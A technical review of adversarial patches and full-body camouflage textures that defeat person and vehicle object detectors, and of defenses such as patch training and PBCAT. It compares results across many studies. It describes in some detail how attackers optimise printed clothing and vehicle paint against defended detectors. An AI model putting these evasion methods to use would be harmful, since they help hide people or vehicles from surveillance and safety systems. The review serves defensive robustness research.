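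Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested what happens when the attacker responds to the training. They trained YOLOv10 on patches computed to hide people, computed new patches against the trained detector, trained again on those, and continued for five rounds. On images without patches, average precision stayed at 0.59 or fell to 0.58 after training (averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, a stricter measure than AP50). Grey squares in place of the patches lowered average precision to about 0.52 because they covered part of each person.

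In the simplest version, with one new patch per round, adversarial patches lowered detection performance by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. All the trained detectors resisted the first round of patches better than the untrained one did, but they recovered only part of the loss against newly computed patches. When training used three new patches per round and discarded the old ones, detectors also became worse at handling the previous round's patches. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set largely fixed this.

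Bayer and colleagues used a cruder procedure than the step-by-step training described above, since they kept the patches fixed during each training run. Their training patches were also larger than the main test patches. The training patches were 75% to 90% as wide as the shorter side of a person's box, and the main test patches were 50% as wide. They acknowledge that they did not examine the effect of such mismatches, so a closer match might have given better protection.

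Each of their patches took about 3.5 hours to compute on one graphics card. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten this process for YOLOv5 by computing each patch on a small random sample of images, starting from the previous patch. They produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while the usual method took 49 hours for one. The faster patches were slightly weaker, with an attack success rate of 60%, compared with 67% for the usual method. Both rates include many objects that the detector would have missed anyway, since its recall on unpatched images was about 60%. Lee and colleagues report that training on the 25 patches made the detector more robust.

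Li and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they tested one part of their method alone. They trained the detector Faster R-CNN on square patches only, then used the attack of Thys and colleagues to compute a patch against it. AP50 for people was 35.4%, slightly below the 37.3% of an ordinary detector under the same attack. One possible reason is that the training patches could change each pixel value by only a quarter of its range, while the attacker's patch could be any colour.

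### Defenses that remove the patch

Many defenses try to find a patch and remove it before the detector sees the image, without changing the detector's weights. Zheng and colleagues separate those that use a trained network to outline the patch, such as SAC, from those that look for typical signs of one, such as Jedi, which searches for areas of unusually high entropy (a measure of how irregular the pixel values are). PatchCleanser, a defense for classifiers, covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the classifier's answers, so it doesn't need to find the patch. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser guaranteed the correct label for up to 60% of sign images against any patch covering 2.4% of the image, after the classifier had also trained on masked images. All these defenses assume that the adversarial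 pattern is a small region, separate enough from the object that the model can still recognize what remains. Wang, Lau and colleagues report that several patches or one large patch can defeat ObjectSeeker, a similar defense for detectors. On a vehicle in full-body camouflage, removing the pattern would remove most of the vehicle.

### Patches of other sizes and shapes

Patch training doesn't need to remove anything, so it could in principle work against larger patterns. To test this, Wu and colleagues took face classifiers they had trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the image and attacked them with square patches of increasing size.

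| Patch, share of image | Ordinary training | Trained on 70 × 70 squares | Trained on 100 × 50 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 97% | 98% |
| 15% | 19% | 97% | 97% |
| 20% | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| 25% | 6% | 44% | 24% |

The protection held for patches up to one and a half times the trained size, then dropped quickly. Some of the drop may come from the larger patches hiding the face, which the test could not rule out because it had no plain patches for comparison. Shape seemed to matter less than size. The same kind of training, using only single rectangles, also helped against patterned eyeglass frames and groups of small stickers on stop signs.

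Patch training can protect well against patches similar in size and kind to those used in training, though the evidence is stronger for classifiers than for detectors. Lee and colleagues warn that a patch-trained model may be robust only to patches like these, and the results for detectors give little reason to expect broader robustness.

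## Defended detectors tested against full-body textures

The most direct evidence on larger patterns comes from tests on people in patterned clothing. Li and colleagues trained the detector Faster R-CNN on square patches alone, then generated two clothing textures to attack it. AP50 for people was 1.6% with one texture and 0.8% with the other. An ordinary detector scored 0.2% and 0.3% under the same attacks, so training on patches gave almost no protection.

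The full method, PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training), scored about 60% and 56%. It still uses patches, but breaks them into pieces and adds noise to the whole image. Most of the protection seems to depend on these two changes.

### The two clothing textures

The first texture, AdvTexture, comes from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022). It is a repeating pattern, similar to the repeated tiles that some attackers put on vehicles. A tailor can cut clothes of any shape from the printed cloth, and a camera sees some of the pattern from every side. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attacker still optimises AdvTexture much like a flat patch, using random crops of the pattern.

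The second texture, AdvCaT, is closer to vehicle camouflages such as FCA and RAUCA. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) optimised a UV map of a T-shirt and trousers by rendering a 3D model of a person wearing them from many angles with a differentiable renderer. They wanted the result to pass as ordinary camouflage clothing, so they allowed only blotches of a few fixed colours. Each colour has control points on the map, and a spot is more likely to take a colour the closer it lies to that colour's points. The optimiser moves these points to change the shapes of the blotches.

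The optimisation also warped the clothes at random to allow for folds in the cloth. Printed clothes made this way hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in 86% of test images, compared with 19% for clothes optimised without the warping and 0% for a random camouflage pattern.

AdvTexture and AdvCaT affect Faster R-CNN differently, but AP50 doesn't show the difference. Hu, Chu and colleagues measured each texture's success rate against an ordinary detector while varying how much a box had to overlap the person to count as a detection. When the required overlap was lowered from 0.5 to 0.1, AdvTexture's success rate fell from 99.98% to 21.73%, while AdvCaT's barely changed, from 99.52% to 99.21%. So with AdvTexture, the detector usually still drew a box over the person, but the box fit badly and was probably much too large. AP50 counts such a box as a miss even though it would still alert an operator,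 so AdvCaT is the better test of whether a defended detector detects the person at all.

### How PBCAT trains a detector

PBCAT starts from a detector whose backbone, the part that turns an image into features, has already been adversarially trained as an image classifier. Each labelled object in a training photograph has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, with sides about 28% as long as the diagonal of the object's bounding box.

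The program divides this square into an 8 by 8 grid. In each of the 64 cells, it averages the size of the loss gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to the pixels there would affect the loss. It keeps the 32 cells with the largest averages and drops the rest. Then it adds faint noise to the entire image. The complete alteration is

$$\delta=\delta_p\odot M+\delta_g,\qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty\le \tfrac{64}{255},\qquad \|\delta_g\|_\infty\le \tfrac{4}{255},$$

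where $\delta_p$ is the patch, $\delta_g$ is the global noise, and the mask $M$ is 1 in the cells that were kept and 0 everywhere else. The noise is too faint for a person to notice.

Li and colleagues give two main reasons for the noise. An unfamiliar attack may alter any part of the image, so the noise trains the detector on alterations everywhere. The noise is also faint enough to leave the object recognizable, whereas a strong alteration of the same extent could erase the object.

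Choosing the cells takes no extra pass through the network. PBCAT also saves time by updating the alteration and the weights from the same backward pass, a technique called free adversarial training. After each pass, it changes the weights to lower the loss, moves the alteration one step in the direction that raises the loss, and runs the same batch of photographs again.

Each batch goes through the network eight times in a row, and the program makes only an eighth as many rounds through the photographs. Six of these rounds, for example, take as many passes as 48 ordinary rounds. Each step can change a patch pixel by 8/255, so a pixel that starts at zero needs eight steps in the same direction to reach its limit. The program doesn't reset the alteration between batches, so each batch builds on the changes made during the previous one.

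PBCAT took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD, which applies the same technique to global noise alone. Li and colleagues attribute most of the difference to selecting patch locations, which ran on the CPU. They say PBCAT requires a similar amount of computation to standard training, but they don't report a training time for the latter, so the comparison is based on the number of passes.

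### Which parts of the training helped

The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP50 for detecting people. The attacker computed each pattern with full knowledge of the defense. AdvPatch is the printed-patch attack of Thys and colleagues.

| Defense | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| SAC (removes patches) | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi (removes patches) | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
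| FNC (limits strong internal signals) | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Training on noise only (AdvOD) | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Training on square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Random half of the cells and noise | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Cells chosen by gradient and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% or 63.3% | 56.4% |

Li and colleagues report 60.2% for PBCAT against AdvTexture in their main results, but 63.3% in two of the tables that compare versions of the method. Their claimed improvement of 29.7 points over AdvOD matches the lower figure. The results for the other two attacks are identical in both places, so the tables probably describe the same detector. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions.

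Defenses that remove patches did fairly well against patches but failed against textures, as one would expect when the pattern covers most of the person. FNC also left AP50 at 6% or below, even though it limits unusually strong signals anywhere inside the network rather than looking for patches. None of the ten defenses that don't rely on adversarial training exceeded 6% AP50 against either texture.

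Training on square patches alone didn't help even against the patch attack, as described in the previous section. Adding noise to the patches made a large difference, but training on noise alone worked better against both textures. The patches may have made the detector less robust to textures while making it more robust to other patches. The comparison isn't exact because AdvOD, the noise-only model, already existed and was trained with somewhat different settings. For example, it used each batch four times instead of eight. Testing PBCAT without its patches would have settled the question, but the comparison of components doesn't include that version.

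Patches helped against textures only after the program broke them up. Keeping a random half of the cells raised AP50 against AdvCaT from 19.5% to 47.0% but lowered it against AdvTexture from 24.9% to 14.2%. Choosing the cells by gradient improved both scores. This may work because scattered fragments keep the detector from learning to recognize a neat square, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

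The results also depend heavily on the settings:

| Change to PBCAT | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 64 cells, half kept | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| 16 cells | 78.3% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
| Every pixel its own cell | 67.4% | 20.4% | 59.4% |
| 30% of cells kept | 51.3% | 43.7% | 52.6% |
| 70% of cells kept | 63.0% | 19.0% | 43.7% |

Keeping 70% of the cells instead of half lowered AP50 against AdvTexture by 41 points. Each figure appears to come from a single trained detector, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. The standard settings also did best against AdvTexture, the attack used for the headline result, which makes that result of 60% look somewhat optimistic. All five versions scored between 44% and 59% against AdvCaT, which is better evidence that the method works.

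PBCAT outperforms AdvOD, which trains on noise alone, by 29.7 points against AdvTexture but by only 16.8 points against AdvCaT, the texture that hides people from an ordinary detector more completely.

Training on larger patches, which cover more of the body as textures do, weakened the defense against both textures that Li and colleagues tested. They used patches divided into 16 cells. Making the sides one and a half times as long lowered AP50 from 50.8% to 49.1% against AdvTexture and from 46.2% to 38.5% against AdvCaT. Doubling the sides lowered it to 24.6% and 43.6%, respectively, and also reduced protection against ordinary patches. They speculate that a large, strong alteration destroys too much information about the object, or that the network lacks the capacity to learn from it.

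### Noise training and its cost

The success of noise training is surprising, because Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, designed AdvOD only for faint noise. They had found that earlier adversarially trained detectors were less robust than reported. One detector's reported AP50 under attack was 41.5%, but it fell to 0.7% when they repeated the attack with smaller steps.

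Li, Chen and Hu started from a backbone that had already been adversarially trained on a much larger set of photographs, whereas earlier researchers had used backbones trained on ordinary images. They then changed the backbone only slowly. On a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, this raised the AP50 of Faster R-CNN under a noise attack from 19.0% to 32.2%.

The backbone may matter for textures too. Li and colleagues also tested MTD, an older form of noise training, without a robust backbone. MTD reached 34.5% against AdvCaT, not far below AdvOD, but only 1.4% against AdvTexture. But a robust backbone isn't enough on its own. The detector trained on square patches presumably started from one too, and it failed against both textures.

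Noise training also makes detectors less accurate on ordinary images. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, AdvOD lowered the AP50 of Faster R-CNN from 62.2% to 49.3%. For small objects, average precision over stricter overlap thresholds fell from 24.3% to 15.0%. That loss would matter when looking for vehicles from a drone, where each vehicle may cover only a few pixels.

PBCAT seems to lose very little accuracy at detecting people. Its AP50 was 95.4% on unaltered photographs of people, against 96.2% for the ordinary detector, and 92.5% on rendered people in ordinary clothes, against 86.4%. But Li and colleagues give no clean score for all 80 kinds of object. Since they adopted most of AdvOD's training procedure, a loss similar to AdvOD's on COCO seems likely.

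On COCO, with a patch computed for each object, PBCAT reached an AP50 of 37.8% averaged over all 80 object classes, compared with 30.7% for AdvOD and 18.4% for the ordinary detector. The classes include cars and trucks, so this is weak evidence that the training helps with patched vehicles. There are no separate figures for vehicles, and the patches covered at most 5% of each bounding box.

### Results on other detectors

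Li and colleagues repeated the clothing tests with two detectors, the single-stage FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS | AdvOD | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
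| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

PBCAT had the best score in every column, but it left FCOS vulnerable to AdvCaT and DN-DETR vulnerable to AdvTexture. Noise training substantially protected Faster R-CNN against textures but did nothing for DN-DETR, and it made FCOS considerably worse against the patch attack. Tests on Faster R-CNN alone would not have revealed these differences. The training patches for FCOS and DN-DETR were smaller and weaker than those for Faster R-CNN, which may explain some of the differences.

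Li and colleagues left out YOLO detectors because these use custom backbones with no adversarially trained versions available, and training one from scratch would have been a large separate project. They expect PBCAT to work on YOLO too, but the omission is a serious gap for vehicles, because the main vehicle camouflage attacks were developed and tested largely on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5.

### A less restricted texture

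AdvCaT has to look like ordinary camouflage clothing, which limits the attacker. Zhang and colleagues kept the rendered person but let the optimiser give every point on the clothes any colour. The resulting texture lowered the AP50 of Faster R-CNN trained with AdvOD to 5.97%, compared with the 39.6% that Li and colleagues measured with AdvCaT. FCOS trained with AdvOD scored 5.24%. A random texture left both detectors above 91%, so an unusual pattern alone doesn't explain the drop.

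The two studies aren't strictly comparable, partly because Zhang and colleagues shrank their images to 416 pixels on a side, and AdvOD has trouble with small objects. But image size seems unlikely to explain most of the 34-point gap, since the same detector did so well on random textures.

The unrestricted texture also models vehicle camouflage better, since most attackers there set no limit on how conspicuous the pattern may be. Zhang and colleagues did not test PBCAT, and nobody else appears to have computed an unrestricted texture against it, so its 56% against AdvCaT may not be its worst case. PBCAT would probably do better than AdvOD against such a texture, but there's little basis for estimating how much better.

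Their tests also show how much the results depend on which detector the attacker targeted. They measured AP50 in simulation, then printed the clothes and filmed two people turning around in them. They counted the attack as successful whenever no box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped the person by more than 0.5.

| Texture computed against | AdvOD's AP50 in simulation | Attack success against AdvOD, printed clothes |
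|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 62.65% | 5.47% |
| AdvOD detector | 5.97% | 76.56% |
| Ordinary, AdvOD and FNC detectors together | 11.08% | 64.84% |

The second row shows that an attacker who has the AdvOD-defended detector can defeat it most of the time with real clothes, so the first row alone makes AdvOD look like a better defense against full-body textures than it is. The attacker may not need to know which defense is in use. Clothes computed against three detectors together succeeded in at least 64.84% of images against each of the nine defenses tested, including several not used in the optimisation.

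This affects how much weight to give the physical evidence for PBCAT. Li and colleagues ran their detector on four videos supplied by the creators of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. They report that it found the people in most frames, where the ordinary detector often failed, but they give no scores. The people were presumably wearing clothes made for the earlier studies, with patterns computed against other detectors. AdvOD also passed tests with patterns computed against other detectors. Li and colleagues consider their digital tests sufficient, and the later section on physical tests examines that view.

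Zhang and colleagues also tested FNC against square patches of increasing size, to cover the range between a small patch and a full set of clothes. At the original size, FNC kept AP50 above 53%, compared with 37.3% for an undefended detector. When the attacker made the sides one and a half times as long and computed the patch against FNC, FNC no longer gave any protection. This failure did not appear with patches computed against the undefended detector, where AP50 stayed above 60% as the patches grew.

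Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University is an author of all five studies of clothing textures and defended detectors described here. This has an advantage, since the group knows its attacks well and has published results that undercut its earlier defense. But no other group has yet confirmed the figures for PBCAT.

### What researchers have tested on vehicles

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* tests camouflaged vehicles against detectors with simple defenses. Its attack uses an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a photograph to resemble either its immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as trees near a parking lot. The generator is trained to preserve the vehicle's shape, match the chosen style and lower the detector's score.

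The table gives AP50 with both kinds of repainting. The aerial photographs show cars in New Zealand from directly above, and the ground photographs come from COCO and include aircraft and boats. ViTDet is a transformer-based detector.

| Photographs | Detector | Original | Matched to surroundings | Matched to scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Faster R-CNN | 85.6% | 15.0% | 16.6% |
| Ground | ViTDet | 91.4% | 19.2% | 12.5% |
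| Aerial | Faster R-CNN | 98.3% | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| Aerial | ViTDet | 97.8% | 13.7% | 11.1% |

The decrease of more than 38% reported in the abstract is the smallest margin over two rival attacks. The drop relative to the original photographs was much larger, between 69 and 87 points. Two patch attacks in the same study were far weaker, leaving AP50 between 74% and 97%. The camouflage's greater coverage probably explains part of that difference, but the generator also adapted the camouflage to each photograph, whereas each patch attack used one design for all of them.

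The researchers tested two defenses on the ground photographs: non-local means denoising, which averages similar areas of an image, and bilateral filtering, which smooths an image while preserving its edges. Denoising raised AP50 to between 27% and 36%, and bilateral filtering raised it to between 21% and 26%. Most of the damage therefore remained, even though the attacker did not try to evade the filters. Neither defense changes the detector's weights, and the study did not test adversarial training.

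In the study's small physical test, the researchers projected 15 images onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and photographed the models with a phone. The camouflage succeeded every time, but a vehicle counted as detected only if its score exceeded 0.948 for the aerial scenes or 0.806 for the ground scenes. The researchers had chosen these cutoffs to give the best balance of misses and false alarms on other images. They report the camouflaged vehicles' scores only as upper limits, the highest being 0.55 for the aerial scenes and 0.71 for the ground scenes, so an operator with a lower cutoff might have found some of them.

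A projector can also throw a new pattern onto the model for every photograph, whereas a painted vehicle has to keep the same one. In a separate digital test, the researchers kept the camouflage fixed and pasted the vehicles into new backgrounds of the same type. AP50 was 38.2% for the camouflaged vehicles and 99.5% for the originals. But each vehicle still appeared from the same side. The method doesn't model the vehicle in three dimensions or account for changes of viewpoint, so it doesn't produce full-body camouflage as FCA and RAUCA do.

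No published study appears to have tested the textures of FCA, ACTIVE, RAUCA or DTA (another camouflage attack of the same type) on a vehicle detector trained on patches or global noise. This applies both to textures taken from the original papers and to new ones computed against the defended detector.

A few studies come close to testing defended detectors against full-body textures. Wang, Lau and colleagues trained a car detector on patches, as the previous section described, but attacked it with patches on the roof. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, defended driving detectors against patches by letting the system move to get a better view. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, tested the finished textures of FCA, DTA, ACTIVE and RAUCA on driving models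 that combine the views of several cameras. They had retrained these models, but only to adapt them to simulated images. Zhou and colleagues suggest adversarial training with camouflage from RAUCA, their own attack, as a defense against it, but that is rendered-camouflage training, which a later section covers.

Testing these detectors against full-body vehicle camouflage looks feasible. Li and colleagues have released their code, they trained their detectors on photographs that include cars and trucks, and the gradients that a camouflage attack needs are freely available. Until someone runs that test, the clothing results are the best guide, but they may overstate how well the defence would work on vehicles. Hu, Chu and colleagues found clothing much harder to texture than rigid objects such as cars, because the printed pattern shifts and folds with the wearer.

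## Why robustness to patches carries over poorly

Several explanations could account for why patch-trained detectors fail against full-body textures. Training on patches provably gives no guarantee against full-body camouflage. Experiments also support the explanations that camouflage changes too much of the object and leaves the detector too few familiar cues, but these experiments used clothed people or undefended detectors. The effects of viewpoint and of failed training on large patches are still conjectures.

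### The limits of the guarantee

Adversarial training guarantees nothing about alterations outside its training set (see the first section). Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) add in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that an attacker who can also use alterations outside the set may raise the loss, and that the training loss doesn't show by how much.

Vehicle camouflage falls outside both the patches and the global noise that PBCAT trains on. If an attacker repaints part of a car door from a brightness of 0.8 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change of 0.6 is about 38 times PBCAT's limit for global noise and more than twice its limit inside patches. Even if a defender allowed any colour inside the patches, the camouflage would still fall outside the training set because it covers the whole body.

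A detector that is perfectly robust to patches can still miss a car in full-body camouflage. For example, a detector might check ten parts of a car, give one point for each part that looks normal, and report a car if the total is at least five. If a patch makes any two parts look abnormal, eight points remain and the detector still reports the car. If camouflage makes eight parts look abnormal, only two points remain and the detector misses it.

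A detector that resisted every possible full-body texture would, however, also resist patches on the bodywork, because an attacker who can repaint the whole body can choose to repaint only one small square.

This argument shows only that patch training doesn't guarantee protection against full-body camouflage, not that a patch-trained detector must fail. It also can't explain why training on global noise gave considerable protection against clothing textures, which lie just as far outside the noise set. The end of this section gives a different explanation for that gain.

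### How much of the vehicle changes

Li and colleagues made the edge of PBCAT's training patch $\sqrt{2}/5$ times the diagonal of the object's box. For a box of width $w$ and height $h$, the patch therefore takes up this share of the box:

$$\frac{\left(\tfrac{\sqrt2}{5}\right)^2\,(w^2+h^2)}{wh}=0.08\left(\frac{w}{h}+\frac{h}{w}\right)$$

A car seen from the side might have a box twice as wide as it is high. The patch then spans 20% of the box, but PBCAT keeps only half of the patch's pieces, so it strongly alters about 10% of the box. If we assume that the car fills 75% of its box and that paint makes up 80% of the visible car, a full-body camouflage alters 60% of the box, about six times as much.

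At least one defense, FNC, fails well before that point. Zhang, Hu and colleagues defeated it with an enlarged patch that, at the same relative size, would cover only 22.5% of the car's box.

In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested noise-trained detectors against patterns that cover different amounts of a person. One was AdvTshirt, a shirt-front patch that covers more of the person than the usual AdvPatch. The table gives AP50 for people, with each pattern computed against the defended detector.

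| Noise-trained detector | No attack | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 96.0% | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| FCOS | 93.9% | 30.5% | 7.2% | 30.1% | 18.3% |
| YOLOv8 | 66.3% | 38.3% | 43.5% | 57.4% | 51.4% |

For Faster R-CNN and FCOS, the larger patch did far more damage than the smaller one. But the two textures did less damage than the shirt patch, even though they cover all of the clothing. This is probably because both textures have restricted designs, since the unrestricted clothing texture in the previous section lowered AP50 to 6%. Large coverage seems to be most dangerous when the attacker can also choose the colours freely.

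The YOLOv8 results don't fit this pattern, since that detector did better against the larger patch and better still against the textures. They also provide some evidence on YOLO, which Li and colleagues left out. YOLOv8's own backbone had forced a severe trade-off between accuracy and robustness, so Zhang, Chang and colleagues replaced it with the type used in the other detectors. The resulting detector had an AP50 of only 66% on ordinary photographs.

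Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested defenses against clothes printed with a pattern computed to fool several detectors at once, and their results also suggest that coverage matters. Most defenses did best when the person stood side-on, probably because the camera saw less of the pattern. From the front, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defense. A car, unlike a person, shows its longest stretch of paint from the side.

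None of these experiments varied coverage alone. The shirt patch also bends with the cloth, and the textures were on rendered people while the patches were on photographs. So the experiments support the coverage explanation for people, but they don't show how much of the failure is due to coverage.

### What the detector can still see

A patch on a door leaves the roof, hood and other doors unchanged. A detector trained against patches can learn to give the patch little weight and recognize the car from the rest. FCA-style camouflage leaves only the outline, glass, tires and lights unchanged. Whether the detector can still recognize the car depends on which cues it uses.

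For several years, the usual view was that image classifiers rely mainly on texture. This view came from a 2019 experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Standard networks tended to name the texture, while people named the shape. If detectors work the same way, repainting a car removes the cue they use most.

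Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They point out that the texture in those images also filled the background and carried pieces of the other object's shape, which gave it an advantage. They removed one cue at a time instead and measured how much of its accuracy a standard network, ResNet-50, retained:

- Smoothing away the texture left 80%.
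- Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares, which destroys the overall shape, left 83%.
- Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as the outline of a wheel, left 28%. People retained 76%.

A newer training recipe raised the last figure for ResNet-50 to 62%, so the dependence on local shape isn't fixed by the architecture.

This makes it less plausible that camouflage works only by removing the vehicle's normal surface. A classifier that keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture should cope with a plain repainted car, and detectors do cope fairly well with random patterns. Adversarial camouflage presumably also adds misleading cues, such as false edges that break up the local shapes of doors and fenders. This is a conjecture, since Burgert and colleagues did not test adversarial patterns or detectors.

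Overhead images may be different. In the same study, networks that classify aerial and satellite scenes lost much more accuracy when the texture was smoothed. But unlike vehicles, many of the classes in those scenes, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by texture.

*Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that changed either the texture or the shape of vehicles. The researchers rendered three-dimensional vehicles onto satellite backgrounds and optimised one texture for all the vehicles, or one pattern of dents and bulges, against three detectors at once. They then tested the results in the same renderer and in Blender, which produces more realistic images.

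The table shows the net share of previously detected vehicles that each change hid, meaning vehicles newly missed minus vehicles newly found.

| Change to the vehicle | Attack's own renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Computed texture over everything | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Computed texture, windows and some other parts left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Random coarse texture in five colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
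| Computed shape, original paint | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Coarse five-colour texture with a milder shape change | 89.3% | 77.9% |

Leaving the windows and a few other parts unpainted reduced the attack's success by 20 points in one renderer and 26 in the other. This is the best evidence on vehicles that unpainted parts help a detector, though here again the smaller painted area could explain some or all of the drop.

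The full texture hid most vehicles without changing their shape, so the outline alone wasn't enough for the detectors to find them. But the detectors clearly also used shape, because deforming the vehicles under their original paint hid 79% to 90% of them. The paper concludes that shape attacks are less effective than unrestricted textures, but in Blender the shape attack did better.

These vehicles were small. At 12.5 cm per pixel, a 4.5-metre car is only 36 pixels long, so a detector has few other details to use. All three detectors were also undefended. Patch training might teach a detector to rely more on outline and wheels, in which case an adversarial texture would reduce its performance less and a change of shape would reduce it more. Running both attacks on a patch-trained detector would test this.

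### Changes with viewpoint

A training patch pasted onto a photograph appears as a flat square facing the camera, so the detector may never learn what an adversarial pattern looks like on a curved panel seen at an angle.

No experiment has isolated this effect, so it remains a conjecture. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) provide some indirect support in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They trained a CIFAR10 classifier on global noise and attacked it with small rotations and shifts of the image. Its accuracy was about 9%, hardly better than an ordinary classifier's 5.9%. Training on both noise and rotations raised accuracy to 65.7% when the attacker could choose either one. When the attacker blended the two, accuracy fell to 56.0%, even though each was weaker than in training. However, they moved the whole image rather than wrapping a pattern around an object.

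There is also reason to expect robustness to patches to carry over. A full-body texture is a compromise between views, while the program computes each training patch for a single photograph, so the patch is the better-fitted attack from any given view. PBCAT also used no three-dimensional images in training and still kept an AP50 of 56% against AdvCaT on rendered people, so a detector can gain some protection without training on rendered patterns. Researchers could separate the effect of viewpoint from that of coverage by training one detector on a full-body pattern pasted flat and another on the same pattern rendered in three dimensions.

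### Training on larger patches

Training on larger patches would narrow the coverage gap, but it made PBCAT less robust to textures. Li and colleagues call this a training collapse and speculate that large patterns erase the object or exceed the model's capacity.

The guess is reasonable for patches of any colour, but it fits their own experiment less well. If they kept the standard strength, each pixel could change by only a quarter of its range, and the program still dropped half of the pieces, so much of the person should have remained recognizable. "Collapse" is also a strong word for the outcome. When the patches had twice the standard edge length, the detector's score against AdvPatch fell from 78.3% to 63.4%, still well above the 37.3% of an undefended detector.

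Even if the guess is right, it may not apply to training on painted vehicles. A large pasted patch can cover a car's wheels, windows and outline, but paint leaves them visible, so a person can still recognize the car.

### Earlier work on other kinds of attack

Researchers studied how robustness transfers between attacks long before anyone tested it on clothing. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained image classifiers on five types of alteration at various strengths and tested them against 32 attacks. Training on strong elastic deformations, which warp the image, improved accuracy against strong deformations but reduced it against every other type.

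They also found that the choice of training attack matters. Training on attacks that limit the total squared change to the image, which permits larger changes in a few places, gave slightly less protection against global noise than training on global noise did, but more protection against everything else.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a conflict between two kinds of robustness can be unavoidable, at least in a simple statistical model. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and the following features:

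$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1),\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The feature $x_0$ is a strong clue to the label. Each of the other $d$ features is a random number whose average is shifted slightly towards the label. Each is a very weak clue alone, but together they are informative, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how informative.

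A classifier can rely on $x_0$, which faint noise can't reverse but one large change can. If it instead adds up the weak features, one large change makes little difference, but an attacker can make them all point to the wrong label by shifting every feature by $2\eta$. This shift is tiny when $d$ is large. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in this setting, no classifier can do better than guessing on average over the two attacks.

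The single large change resembles a patch, and the faint shift resembles global noise. But the proof applies only to this artificial data, and real detectors can do better. For example, adding noise to PBCAT's square patches improved its results against both patches and textures.

On CIFAR10, the conflict was milder. A classifier trained on concentrated changes was right 53.4% of the time against faint global noise it had never seen, compared with 0% for an ordinary classifier and 71.0% for one trained on the noise itself. Robustness therefore carried over quite well in that direction, but PBCAT's results with square patches show that it need not carry over when a detector faces textures.

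Recent results are also mixed. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR10 classifier on global noise and tested it against 12 attacks, including the noise. Accuracy averaged 48.7%, from 76% against the mildest to 6% against slight warping. When the attacker could pick the most damaging of the 12 for each image, accuracy was 1.3%. The worst case is the better guide for a military operator because an opponent will choose the attack that works.

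They also took a classifier trained to resist one type of noise and fine-tuned it on warping alone. Its accuracy against warping rose from 2% to 54.5%, but its accuracy against the original noise fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. A defender who fine-tunes a patch-trained detector on camouflage might similarly lose some protection against patches, unless patches stay in the training set.

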